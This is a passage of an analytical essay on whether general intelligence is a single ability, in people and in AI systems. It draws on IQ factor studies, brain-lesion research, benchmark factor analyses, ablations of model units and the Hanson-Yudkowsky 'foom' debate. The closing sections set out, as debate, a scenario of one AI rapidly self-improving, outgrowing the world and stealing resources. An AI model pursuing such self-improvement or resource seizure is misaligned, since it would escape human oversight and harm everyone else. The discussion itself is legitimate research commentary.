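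Researchers can test the model's prediction about growth by following people over time. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017), Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues tested 563 adolescents and young adults twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning improved more in vocabulary. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019), Kievit, Hofman and Nation found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight.

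However, *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* re-analyses the data from the older group and suggests that the result is a statistical artefact. Suppose two people get the same low score in reasoning, but one of them has an excellent vocabulary. Because the two abilities go together, that person was probably unlucky on the reasoning test and will score higher next time, even if vocabulary did nothing to help. The study of children used the same kind of statistical model, so the same objection may apply to it.

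The three explanations are compatible, and van der Maas and colleagues think all of them may be partly true. Only Spearman's explanation involves a single general ability, and the scores alone are not evidence for it over the other two.

### What brain injuries show

Kovacs and Conway give the example of John, who does well on both vocabulary and shape rotation. Someone who is good at one is likely to be good at the other, but this correlation doesn't show that John uses the same ability for both. Evidence from injuries might show whether he does. If he uses the same ability, an injury that ruins his performance on one test should damage his performance on the other, but some patients lose spatial abilities and keep verbal ones, while others do the reverse.

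Changes in test scores over time also suggest that general intelligence is not a single ability. In the twentieth century, scores on Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes, rose by as much as 15 IQ points per generation. Scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only two or three points in half a century. A rise in a single general ability should have raised all of these scores. Defenders of g can answer that only narrower abilities changed. Kovacs and Conway accept that this is possible, but think the evidence from brain injuries is harder to dismiss.

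But brain injuries also provide the best evidence that something fairly general has a location in the brain. The neuroscientist John Duncan has linked fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge, to the multiple-demand network. This set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes becomes active during many kinds of difficult task. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* mentions tests of working memory, switching attention and holding back a response.

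*Binet's Error* describes an experiment by Duncan that suggests what the network might do. People watch a rapid stream of paired letters and digits and must read out only the letters on one side until a cue signals a switch. Some people understand and remember these instructions but still fail to follow them, and patients with frontal damage are prone to this.

Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, studied 80 patients with damage to a limited part of the brain. They mapped two systems using brain scans of healthy people. During the scans, 63 people did a demanding memory task, which activates the multiple-demand network, and 220 read sentences, which activates the language system. The researchers then estimated how much of each patient's damage fell within each system. Nobody had tested the patients before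 their injuries, so the researchers estimated their earlier fluid intelligence from their age and a reading test.

Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence (a correlation of −0.30), while damage to the language system made practically no difference (0.04). Damage to the language system did predict poor scores on a test of listing words that begin with a given letter, after allowing for fluid intelligence. So the effects depended on where the damage was, not only on how much there was. But damage to the multiple-demand network accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variance in the patients' loss of fluid intelligence.

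A larger study points to a different location. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, gave twelve of Raven's puzzles to 227 patients and 165 healthy people. The healthy group solved 8.7 on average. Patients with damage outside the frontal lobes solved 8.1, which was not significantly worse. Those with damage to the left frontal lobe solved 7.7, and those with damage to the right frontal lobe solved 6.5. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network made a significant difference to scores.

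Cipolotti and colleagues also question the role of the parietal lobe. An earlier analysis of Woolgar's 80 patients had found a strong correlation between network damage and fluid intelligence among those with parietal injuries, but only nine patients had such injuries. Among the 20 such patients in the newer study, the correlation was close to zero.

The newer study also has weaknesses. Only 23 of the patients with scans had no damage to the network, so the study could have missed a modest effect. It also measured the share of each injury that lay inside the network, whereas Woolgar and colleagues measured the amount. By the newer study's measure, a tiny injury entirely inside the network counts as more extensive than a huge one that is half inside it. Cipolotti and colleagues accept that their findings do not rule out Duncan's view.

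Later findings are more complicated. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, tested 247 patients and found that one network in the right frontal lobe mattered for analogies, deductions and Raven's puzzles. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned healthy people and found that working out a rule from examples engaged the multiple-demand network, but judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises engaged other regions. *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* reports a frontal network, separate from the multiple-demand network, that responds to both kinds of reasoning and to multiplication and division.

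These studies agree that the frontal lobes matter especially for solving unfamiliar problems. This is an exception to the picture of a hundred equal abilities spread evenly through the mind, but the frontal lobes are still some way from being an organ of general intelligence. Frontal damage often leaves a person's overall IQ intact, because many IQ questions test knowledge. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) derives a measure of g from a range of tests in 241 patients and links it partly to the connections between brain regions. *Fractionating Human Intelligence* attributes g to the fact that many tasks use several brain networks at once.

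A part can also be necessary for many jobs without being able to do any of them alone. Closing a city's main road junction would delay deliveries across the city, but building a copy of that junction in a village with no delivery service would not give the village one.

### Mice and chimpanzees

Psychologists have looked for a general factor in other animals too. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, which included finding their way through water and learning to avoid danger. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and one factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance. The correlations were weak, although 38 per cent sounds close to the human figure. With five tasks, the first factor would account for 20 per cent even if the scores were completely unrelated, and 38 per cent corresponds to an average correlation of only a little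 over 0.2.

The evidence from chimpanzees is mixed. In 2010, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave about a hundred chimpanzees a varied set of tests and found no general factor. William Hopkins and colleagues used a similar set in 2014 and reported a general factor that was partly heritable.

Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed this research in 2017. They concluded that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still need to show that the statistical factor reflects intelligence. For example, a mouse might do better on all five tasks because it is calmer, or because it is hungrier and the reward is food, without being more intelligent.

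In a commentary published with the review, David Shuker and colleagues objected that it confused a pattern in scores with a feature of minds. They argued that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, so we learn little about how a species thinks, or how its thinking evolved, by finding it there. This is the earlier distinction between a thermometer and an index, and the objection seems right as far as it goes. If all mice were equally good at each of the five tasks, their scores would show no general factor, but the mice could still learn all five. Whether an animal is a general intelligence therefore depends more on the range of problems it can solve than on whether scores correlate within its species.

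### Minds as bundles of specialised abilities

Some psychologists think the search for one general ability was a mistake from the start. Howard Gardner argued in 1983 that people have several distinct intelligences, including linguistic, musical, spatial and bodily ones. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* explains that Gardner thinks evolution has prepared us for certain mental operations and left us poor at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex visual processing, yet it isn't obvious why that ability should be grouped with solving verbal puzzles.

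Critics of Gardner usually reply that most of these intelligences correlate. When Beth Visser and colleagues tested 200 adults on all of them in 2006, the linguistic, spatial and logical tests shared a substantial general factor, while bodily skills were much less related to it. This is evidence against the claim that the intelligences are unrelated, but it can't show that they are one ability, for the reason Thomson gave.

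Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife, with a different tool for each problem our ancestors faced. Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people fail to see that they need to turn over the A and the 7 to test the rule. But if the rule is that beer drinkers must be over eighteen, which has the same logic, most people know at once that they should check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old. Cosmides attributed the difference to a specialised ability to catch cheats.

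Dan Sperber and colleagues replied in 1995 that changing the wording and context could make people do well on versions without cheats, so the result may reflect how people understand the question. A broader difficulty is that people do many things that evolution can't have supplied a tool for. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan tells Scientific American that schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which were out of reach for people a few hundred years ago. He takes this as a reason to doubt that tests of general intelligence measure anything more than current culture and circumstances. It also shows that people can greatly extend their abilities, whether those began as one tool or many.

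In the same article, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems require different abilities, and that some abilities conflict. Because their minds are changing so fast, young children learn quickly and flexibly but are bad at long-term planning.

Abilities could compete within each mind even though they correlate positively across a population, meaning that people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Similarly, money that a family spends on its house can't go on its car, yet families with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars, because some families have more to spend.

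So Gopnik may well be right that no single ability solves every kind of problem. Kovacs and Conway would agree, and the test scores are consistent with this. But a mind with many specialised and sometimes conflicting abilities can still be competent across a very wide range of problems, as human minds are. If "general intelligence" means that kind of breadth, people have it, and a machine could have it without any one thing that corresponds to g.

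## Is general intelligence one thing in AI systems?

Psychologists learn how the mind is organised from test scores and whatever brain injuries people happen to suffer. AI researchers can give the same tests to hundreds of language models. If a model's parameters are public, researchers can also switch off any part of it and see what it can no longer do. So AI researchers have a better chance of finding out whether general intelligence is a single thing in AI systems than psychologists have of finding out whether it is in people.

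### Scores that rise together

A language model that is good at one subject is usually good at others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, collected the scores of 3,862 models from a public website and discarded near-copies, which left 591. Their twelve tests covered subjects such as mathematics, history, ethics and common sense. Every test correlated positively with every other, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. The usual figures for people are lower, at 0.45 to 0.50 and 40 to 50 per cent.

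Some of the difference comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so they can answer hundreds of questions on each subject, and long tests contain less random error. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the twelve tests measured spatial ability, and a narrower range of tests tends to produce higher correlations.

Other researchers have found the same pattern with different models and tests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 models and found that the first principal component carried nearly 80 per cent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that accounts for 75 per cent across 156 models and ten tests. The figure was only about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability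 + Claudiness*, which used a wider range of tests, all from 2023 or later. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks progress in AI.)

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors instead of one: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the tests, because factor analysis can reveal the structure of abilities only if the tests cover most of them, which took psychologists decades to achieve for people. The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Burnell's comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so a more general factor could underlie all three.

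Epoch AI relies on this pattern in its Capabilities Index, which combines Epoch AI's results from 41 benchmarks into one score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α_b is 2, a model one unit above that level scores 88 per cent and one a unit below it scores 12 per cent. Researchers fit C, D and α to all the known scores together, which lets them compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

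Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on average. They don't believe that a single number captures what a model can do, and say they made that assumption for simplicity. The formula underestimated Anthropic's Claude models on a programming benchmark and overestimated them on one that involved images, where it underestimated Google's Gemini models.

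Epoch AI found a similar contrast in the second principal component of its data. Models that scored high on this component were good at long tasks that involve operating software, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The combination puzzled the author until a colleague said, "it's Claude", which is why the component is called "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant, but it matched what Anthropic seemed to be aiming for.

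### Shared budgets and shared data

Thomson used his hundred small abilities to show that a general factor in people's scores doesn't require a general ability. The same is true of models, but for them we also have to rule out the explanation that some cost far more to train than others.

Suppose several companies train models in law, chemistry and poetry, using separate data for each subject, and nothing a model learns in one subject helps with the others. A company with ten times the money buys ten times as much training in every subject, so its model will be better at all three. Scores in the three subjects will therefore correlate strongly across companies, and a statistician would find a large general factor that measures the size of each company's budget.

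Real models fit this picture to some extent. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the first component rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters.

Release dates have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings on different benchmarks, but cautions that models released years apart will come in the same order on almost any test. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary in a primary school because both grow with age, and the correlation would mostly disappear among eight-year-olds alone.

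Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, attempted the equivalent of the eight-year-olds comparison. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. Krakauer then estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time and subtracted that trend. The first component still accounted for 77 per cent of the remaining variance. So release dates explain some of the general factor but not most of it. Differences in budget may explain more, because two models released in the same month can differ greatly in cost. Most models also learn from much the same internet text, and their developers aim at the same well-known benchmarks.

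Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among those from the next six months, and 64 per cent among later ones, several of which reason at length before they answer. But the last figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer concedes is too few to confirm a second factor.

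Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce the scores we see. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers who raise it improve everything at once. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Claudiness seemed to be slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models had not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. They have since become exceptional at it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. But this doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic could have trained its later models heavily on mathematics.

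What an AI system learns from one task probably carries over to others only in part. Pretraining on ordinary text produced models that beat specialised programs at many language tasks, which is hard to explain if nothing carries over. But developers now spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which they would hardly need if the transfer were complete.

Even in the deep world, a general factor would measure only how models compare with one another. The 591 models in Ilić and Gignac's sample had a stronger general factor than people do, but they answered fewer than half of the questions correctly on average and were not superintelligent.

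A single scale also works badly when it includes people. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) notes that most people get nearly everything right on abstract visual puzzles and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single scale can rank both groups correctly on both tests, so the paper uses four. It estimates that, as of August 2026, the best models had passed every human group in scientific knowledge, including committees of experts, but still trailed individual experts on abstract puzzles. A stable result required strong assumptions, because scores were available for only 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test-taker and test.

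### How uneven current models are

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for questions that people find easy but strong models still get wrong. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, all at Google, kept a question only if at least one model had got it wrong and at least three out of four people had got it right. They then wrote variants with different names, layout or wording but the same logic. The final exam has 136 sets of four questions, and 18 models each answered every question six times.

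| | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries at a set (four per question) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The second column measures reliability, which matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would answer a question correctly on all sixteen tries only about 70 per cent of the time. It does much better because it tends to miss the same few questions every time. Giving it four tries at a question instead of one raises its chance of success only from 97.8 to 97.9 per cent, so these failures look more like gaps in ability than occasional slips. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model always missed and half from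 questions that it sometimes missed.

The blind spots can be very narrow. In one set about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which produced 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three variants produced only 11 wrong answers combined.

Vision was the main weakness, accounting for 73 per cent of wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues compared 19 kinds of question and found that those harder for people tended to be easier for models (a correlation of −0.64). People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the hardest tasks for models, though people found them easy. The two groups answered somewhat different sets of questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable.

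"Easy for people" is also relative. The average person got 91 per cent of the main questions right, even though Kelly and colleagues had already removed the ones people found hardest. The best models now score above 91 per cent, on a single try, on an exam made of questions that earlier models got wrong.

Other apparent weaknesses depend on the harness. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points between two harnesses, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gap to what each one retains. The standard harness carries forward only the model's own notes, while the adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. When ARC Prize set the model to reason only briefly, the gap was wider, with scores of 17.5 and 98.0 per cent.

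OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the same problem in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which struggled to learn over time because the harness discarded its reasoning and cut off older parts of the conversation. A person who kept forgetting their reasoning and had only a few notes would also find a new game difficult. The standard harness lets researchers compare models on equal terms, while the adapted one is closer to how people use models.

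The Remote Labor Index measures finished work on 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total and gathered from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best score was 2.5 per cent when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts it at 15.8 per cent by July 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3 per cent in November.

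The index compares one system with hundreds of specialists, each working in their own trade. No single freelancer could do all 240 projects to a professional standard, so a score of 41.3 per cent does not necessarily mean that a model is well below human level. The index gives a good idea of how much paid work a model could take over, but it is a poor guide to how the model compares with any one person.

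These results show that current models differ in what they are good at, as well as in how good they are. GPT-6 Astra completed about 21 per cent of the freelance projects and Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many, but Claude was less reliable on Humanity's First Exam. Which model is more capable depends on how much you value each kind of task. This contrast resembles the Claudiness that Epoch AI found in older models, since Claude is again stronger on long practical tasks and weaker on an exam with many pictures.

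None of this conflicts with a strong general factor. Most newer models are better than most older ones at nearly everything, even though any particular model can be much better at some things than at others.

### Switching off parts of a model

Experiments on a model's internal units might show whether it has a separate part for each ability, which test scores can't. Each unit, or artificial neuron, produces a number as text passes through the network. To find the units that matter for language, researchers can borrow a method from brain imaging. They give the model ordinary sentences and then meaningless strings, and note which units respond much more strongly to the sentences. They then disable those units, usually by fixing their output at zero, and test the model again.

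A drop in performance means little without a comparison, because disabling any units might have the same effect. Researchers therefore disable an equal number of other units as a control. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) uses two such controls, one with random units and one with the units least active during the task.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that disabling the 1 per cent of units that responded most to a given grammatical rule made language models worse at judging whether sentences were grammatical. Performance fell by 7.61 per cent on average, compared with 1.68 per cent when random units were disabled. So the units matter, but the models could still do most of the task without them.

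*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a more dramatic figure. The paper identifies 5,228 of 458,752 neurons, or about 1.1 per cent, as key to grammar. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the model's next word 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with 3.6 per cent for random neurons. But a change of category isn't always a mistake. Both a noun such as "house" and an adjective such as "wooden" can follow "the old". The result is therefore better evidence that these neurons influence grammar than that the model needs them to produce grammatical sentences.

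The grammar neurons were scattered across all of the network's 32 layers. They can still be a part in the relevant sense, because a part can be spread out. A country's postal service has staff in every town, but a government could abolish it and leave the railways running.

It is harder to show that disabling units removes only one ability. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) criticises earlier attempts to find a "language network" in these models. Fixing units at zero can put the rest of the network into a state that did not occur in training, so performance may suffer regardless of what those units normally do. The method may also pick out a few units with unusually extreme values, and disabling these would do widespread damage. Unless researchers also test other abilities, they can't tell whether they have damaged the model's language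 ability or the model as a whole.

Some units also serve more than one ability. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) studied 20 models and located units involved in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Disabling these units generally also affected the models' grasp of what speakers mean beyond their literal words, as when someone says "it's cold in here" to get a window closed. The two abilities seem to share some units, which makes the models look less like a set of separate tools, one for each task.

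These experiments concern particular abilities, and none of them found a group of units for general intelligence.

### What reasoning models learn

Pretraining produces a base model. Developers can then turn it into a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. One way is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a program rewards successful attempts. Another is distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. If reasoning were a separate part of a model's intelligence, this extra training would be an obvious place to look for it.

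Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to find out what the extra training adds. They first sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's working into five to fifteen kinds by what each sentence does, such as checking an earlier result. For each kind, they found a pattern of activity that makes the base model produce such a sentence when added to its own activity.

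Then they built a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Whenever the two would choose different next words, the hybrid uses the reasoning model's activity to pick which kind of step should come next, and adds the matching pattern to the base model's activity. The hybrid can't copy the reasoning model's answer, because it has only a few patterns to choose from.

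The results below are for reasoning models made from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The last column shows how much of the gap between the base and reasoning models the hybrid closed.

| Training and test | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, school maths | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning, harder maths | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
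| Distillation, school maths | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Distillation, harder maths | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across four model sizes and three tests, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap with models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 per cent of the gap with distilled models. The hybrids needed to intervene on only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens in the reinforcement learning case. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones.

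They also checked that the improvement came from the patterns themselves. When they replaced the patterns with random ones of the same strength, the hybrid did worse than the base model alone. When they used the real patterns but chose among them at random, the hybrid closed only 20 to 28 per cent of the gap.

I think the paper's title is too strong, though. The reasoning model is running the whole time, and the researchers used its word choices to train the patterns, so the base model gets a lot of help. The tests cover only mathematics. On the harder maths test, the hybrid closed 95 per cent of the gap for the smallest model trained by reinforcement learning but only 50 to 60 per cent for the two largest, which leaves more room for the large models to have learned something new. Venhoff and colleagues also accept that the poor results for distillation might come from a weakness in their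 method.

Another result they mention suggests that the addition can be small. In 2025, Ward and colleagues recovered 73 to 90 per cent of reasoning performance with a rank-1 adapter, a very small set of numbers that engineers combine with a model's existing parameters. Engineers can attach or remove such an adapter, so it is highly separable from the rest of the model.

Many reasoning models also let users choose how much they reason. Kelly and colleagues found that when Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its reliability fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on questions about pictures. Users can therefore turn down extended reasoning and leave much of what the model can do almost unchanged, which means it isn't a general ability that improves everything.

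The adapter and the hybrid both depend on a base model that can already do a great deal. A small addition can greatly improve such a model, but it can't do the model's work on its own.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones as emergent. In one example, GPT-3 models' scores on arithmetic problems stayed close to zero until model size reached about 13 billion parameters, then rose steeply. If new abilities appear this way, developers may not know what a larger model can do until they have built it.

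In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the choice of score creates many of these jumps. They argued that steady progress looks like a leap if, for example, a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right. In a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92 per cent of the supposed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for coming close. When they scored arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, improvement was smooth. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough score.

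Ruan and colleagues reached a similar view with a different method. They combined results from many model families, which gave them far more data points than a single family would, and found that several supposedly sudden abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve. They could predict the steep part of the curve from the results of small models. They claim this only for some of the disputed abilities.

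Recent results still depend heavily on the scoring method. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try, but by 29.4 points when all sixteen tries must be right. The Remote Labor Index is also all-or-nothing, because a project counts only if the work is at least as good as a professional's. Its rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year could reflect steady improvement in work that used to fall just short. On Ho and colleagues' scale, which adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty, the best models improved at a fairly constant rate up to late 2025.

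On the other side, ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" in what the best models can do. It found that once a strong model has worked out how a game operates, the model usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. An ability could plausibly appear suddenly this way, since someone who has half understood a puzzle's rule may get no further than someone who hasn't understood it at all. But a model could still come to understand more games gradually.

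Schaeffer and colleagues were right about many of the jumps, but their argument is less reassuring than it may seem. A client who orders a website has no use for one that almost works, and a hacker who gets nine of ten steps right doesn't break in. In such cases the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, and it can rise very fast while the underlying skills improve slowly. Smooth improvement helps people foresee such a rise only if somebody is measuring the underlying skills.

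### Can something emergent also be a part?

General intelligence could both emerge from scaling and be a separable part of an AI system, though people on both sides of the argument about rogue AI sometimes write as if it must be one or the other. The two are compatible because "emerges from scaling" describes how an ability came about and "separable part" describes how it is arranged once it exists. For example, nobody designed the neurons that influence grammar in language models. They took on that role while a training program adjusted the network to predict text, and researchers can now find and disable them.

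In its older sense, "emergent" describes a property of the whole that is located in none of its parts, so an ability that is emergent in this sense can't also be one of the parts. It can still depend on some parts much more than others, and engineers may be able to improve it greatly by changing only a few.

Current models seem to be like this. Their broad competence comes from pretraining, which adjusts all the parameters together, and no experiment described here has found a component that contains it. This supports critics who say that general intelligence is not an ingredient. But the adapter shows that a tiny, removable addition can make a model much better at reasoning if the model is already very capable.

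## Can general intelligence be added to a machine as a separate part?

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky began a long argument about whether one small team could build a machine that rapidly outgrew the rest of the world. They argued mostly on Overcoming Bias, a blog they had shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a jump, over weeks or even hours, that would leave one AI system far smarter than anything else.

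Both expected intelligent machines to make the economy grow much faster, but they disagreed about whether the gains would stay in one place. The gains would stay there only if a team found something compact, such as a few insights that improve almost everything a machine does. Those insights would be quite similar to the ingredient that critics mock.

### Yudkowsky's case for a few deep insights

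Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose engineers plan to make tools that help them make better tools, keep the improvements to themselves, and stop only when they can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, then described Douglas Engelbart, who had come close to trying it. In the 1960s, Engelbart's team built computer tools to improve its own work, and in 1968 it showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a team with the right key insights still needs thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

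Yudkowsky thought the difference was how quickly a competitor's output improves the competitor itself. A better computer mouse does little to improve the mind of the person designing the next one, but a machine that improves its own thinking is immediately a better designer.

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, an Overcoming Bias post summarizing their live debate, Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. Architecture here means a mind's general design, as opposed to the particular things it knows. Hanson listed six reasons Yudkowsky gave for expecting powerful architectural insights, and answered each.

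| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's answer |
|---|---|
| People's mental abilities share a common IQ factor | Other causes could produce it, such as clever people having children together, or abilities that complement one another |
| People make many characteristic errors of reasoning | Every mind trades accuracy for speed and cost, and cheaper computing will buy accuracy without a new insight |
| Humans completely dominate chimpanzees | Humans accumulated insights through culture, which brings only minor benefits until it has enough support |
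| Chimpanzees can't work as scientists in human society | Nor can people with low IQs, who seem to have the same brain architecture, and most animals won't take orders anyway |
| The invention of science allowed progress in many fields | Science needed enough people in contact with each other, not a new kind of brain |
| Researchers who aim at AGI concentrate on architecture and share little content | They are a small group, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

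Hanson's answer about IQ is sound, because Thomson showed that a common factor in test scores doesn't require a common ability. His answer about chimpanzees raises a problem for his position. If culture has a threshold, a modest change in brains was enough to give one species control of the planet, and a modest change in machines might have a similar effect. Hanson replies that chimpanzees couldn't copy what humans had, whereas latecomers to farming and industry copied the pioneers and still made large gains. So even a very powerful insight would give its discoverers a lasting lead only if other people were slow to learn it.

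### Hanson's case for many good parts

Hanson set out the opposing view most fully in a 2014 Overcoming Bias post about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He described the brain as full of well-honed modules, most of which evolved before humans did. He argued that a machine that performs well across a wide range of tasks would probably need thousands of good modules too. To innovate much better than everyone else, it would need much better modules, and building those would be far more work than one project could do. In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another.

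Hanson compared the fear of a local intelligence explosion to a mistake someone in the year 1000 might have made if they knew that something called industry was coming, that it would be powerful and that it involved iron and coal. They might have imagined a blacksmith forging an industry, then waving it about in the town square and ordering everyone to bow down. But industry exists in thousands of places and took thousands of inventions to make work. Hanson thinks intelligence is similar, so there is "no one place to improve it".

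Hanson allows one exception, which is copying a working human brain into software. This would move a great deal of intelligence into a machine at once, without anyone having to create it. He finds a sudden gain plausible here because an emulation that almost works isn't very useful.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a later version in which Hanson compares the scenario to the plot of a super-villain comic. Hanson also specifies that the machine would have to outdo the rest of the world at some combination of stealing resources and making itself smarter. This is narrower than being better at everything, so the absence of a single general ability wouldn't rule the scenario out.

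A weakness of the blacksmith analogy is that many separate parts can have a common source that somebody can improve. For example, a farmer can water a whole field of wheat without attending to every ear.

### What the history of scaling supports

A better pretraining run improves a language model's law, chemistry and poetry at the same time, so in that sense there is one place to improve the model. This counts against Hanson's expectation that engineers would have to improve many modules separately, though neither he nor Yudkowsky clearly predicted such broad improvement.

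Hanson also admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered millions of facts by hand so that a computer could reason with them. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing, and suggested replacing all its English words with random labels to see what it could still do. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since today's leading models work without its database.

His view of hardware has held up less well. During the debate, he guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Such a program can't be ruled out, but AI's progress since about 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computing power. Hanson had written on Overcoming Bias that most successes come when cheaper hardware lets people "implement old methods more vigorously".

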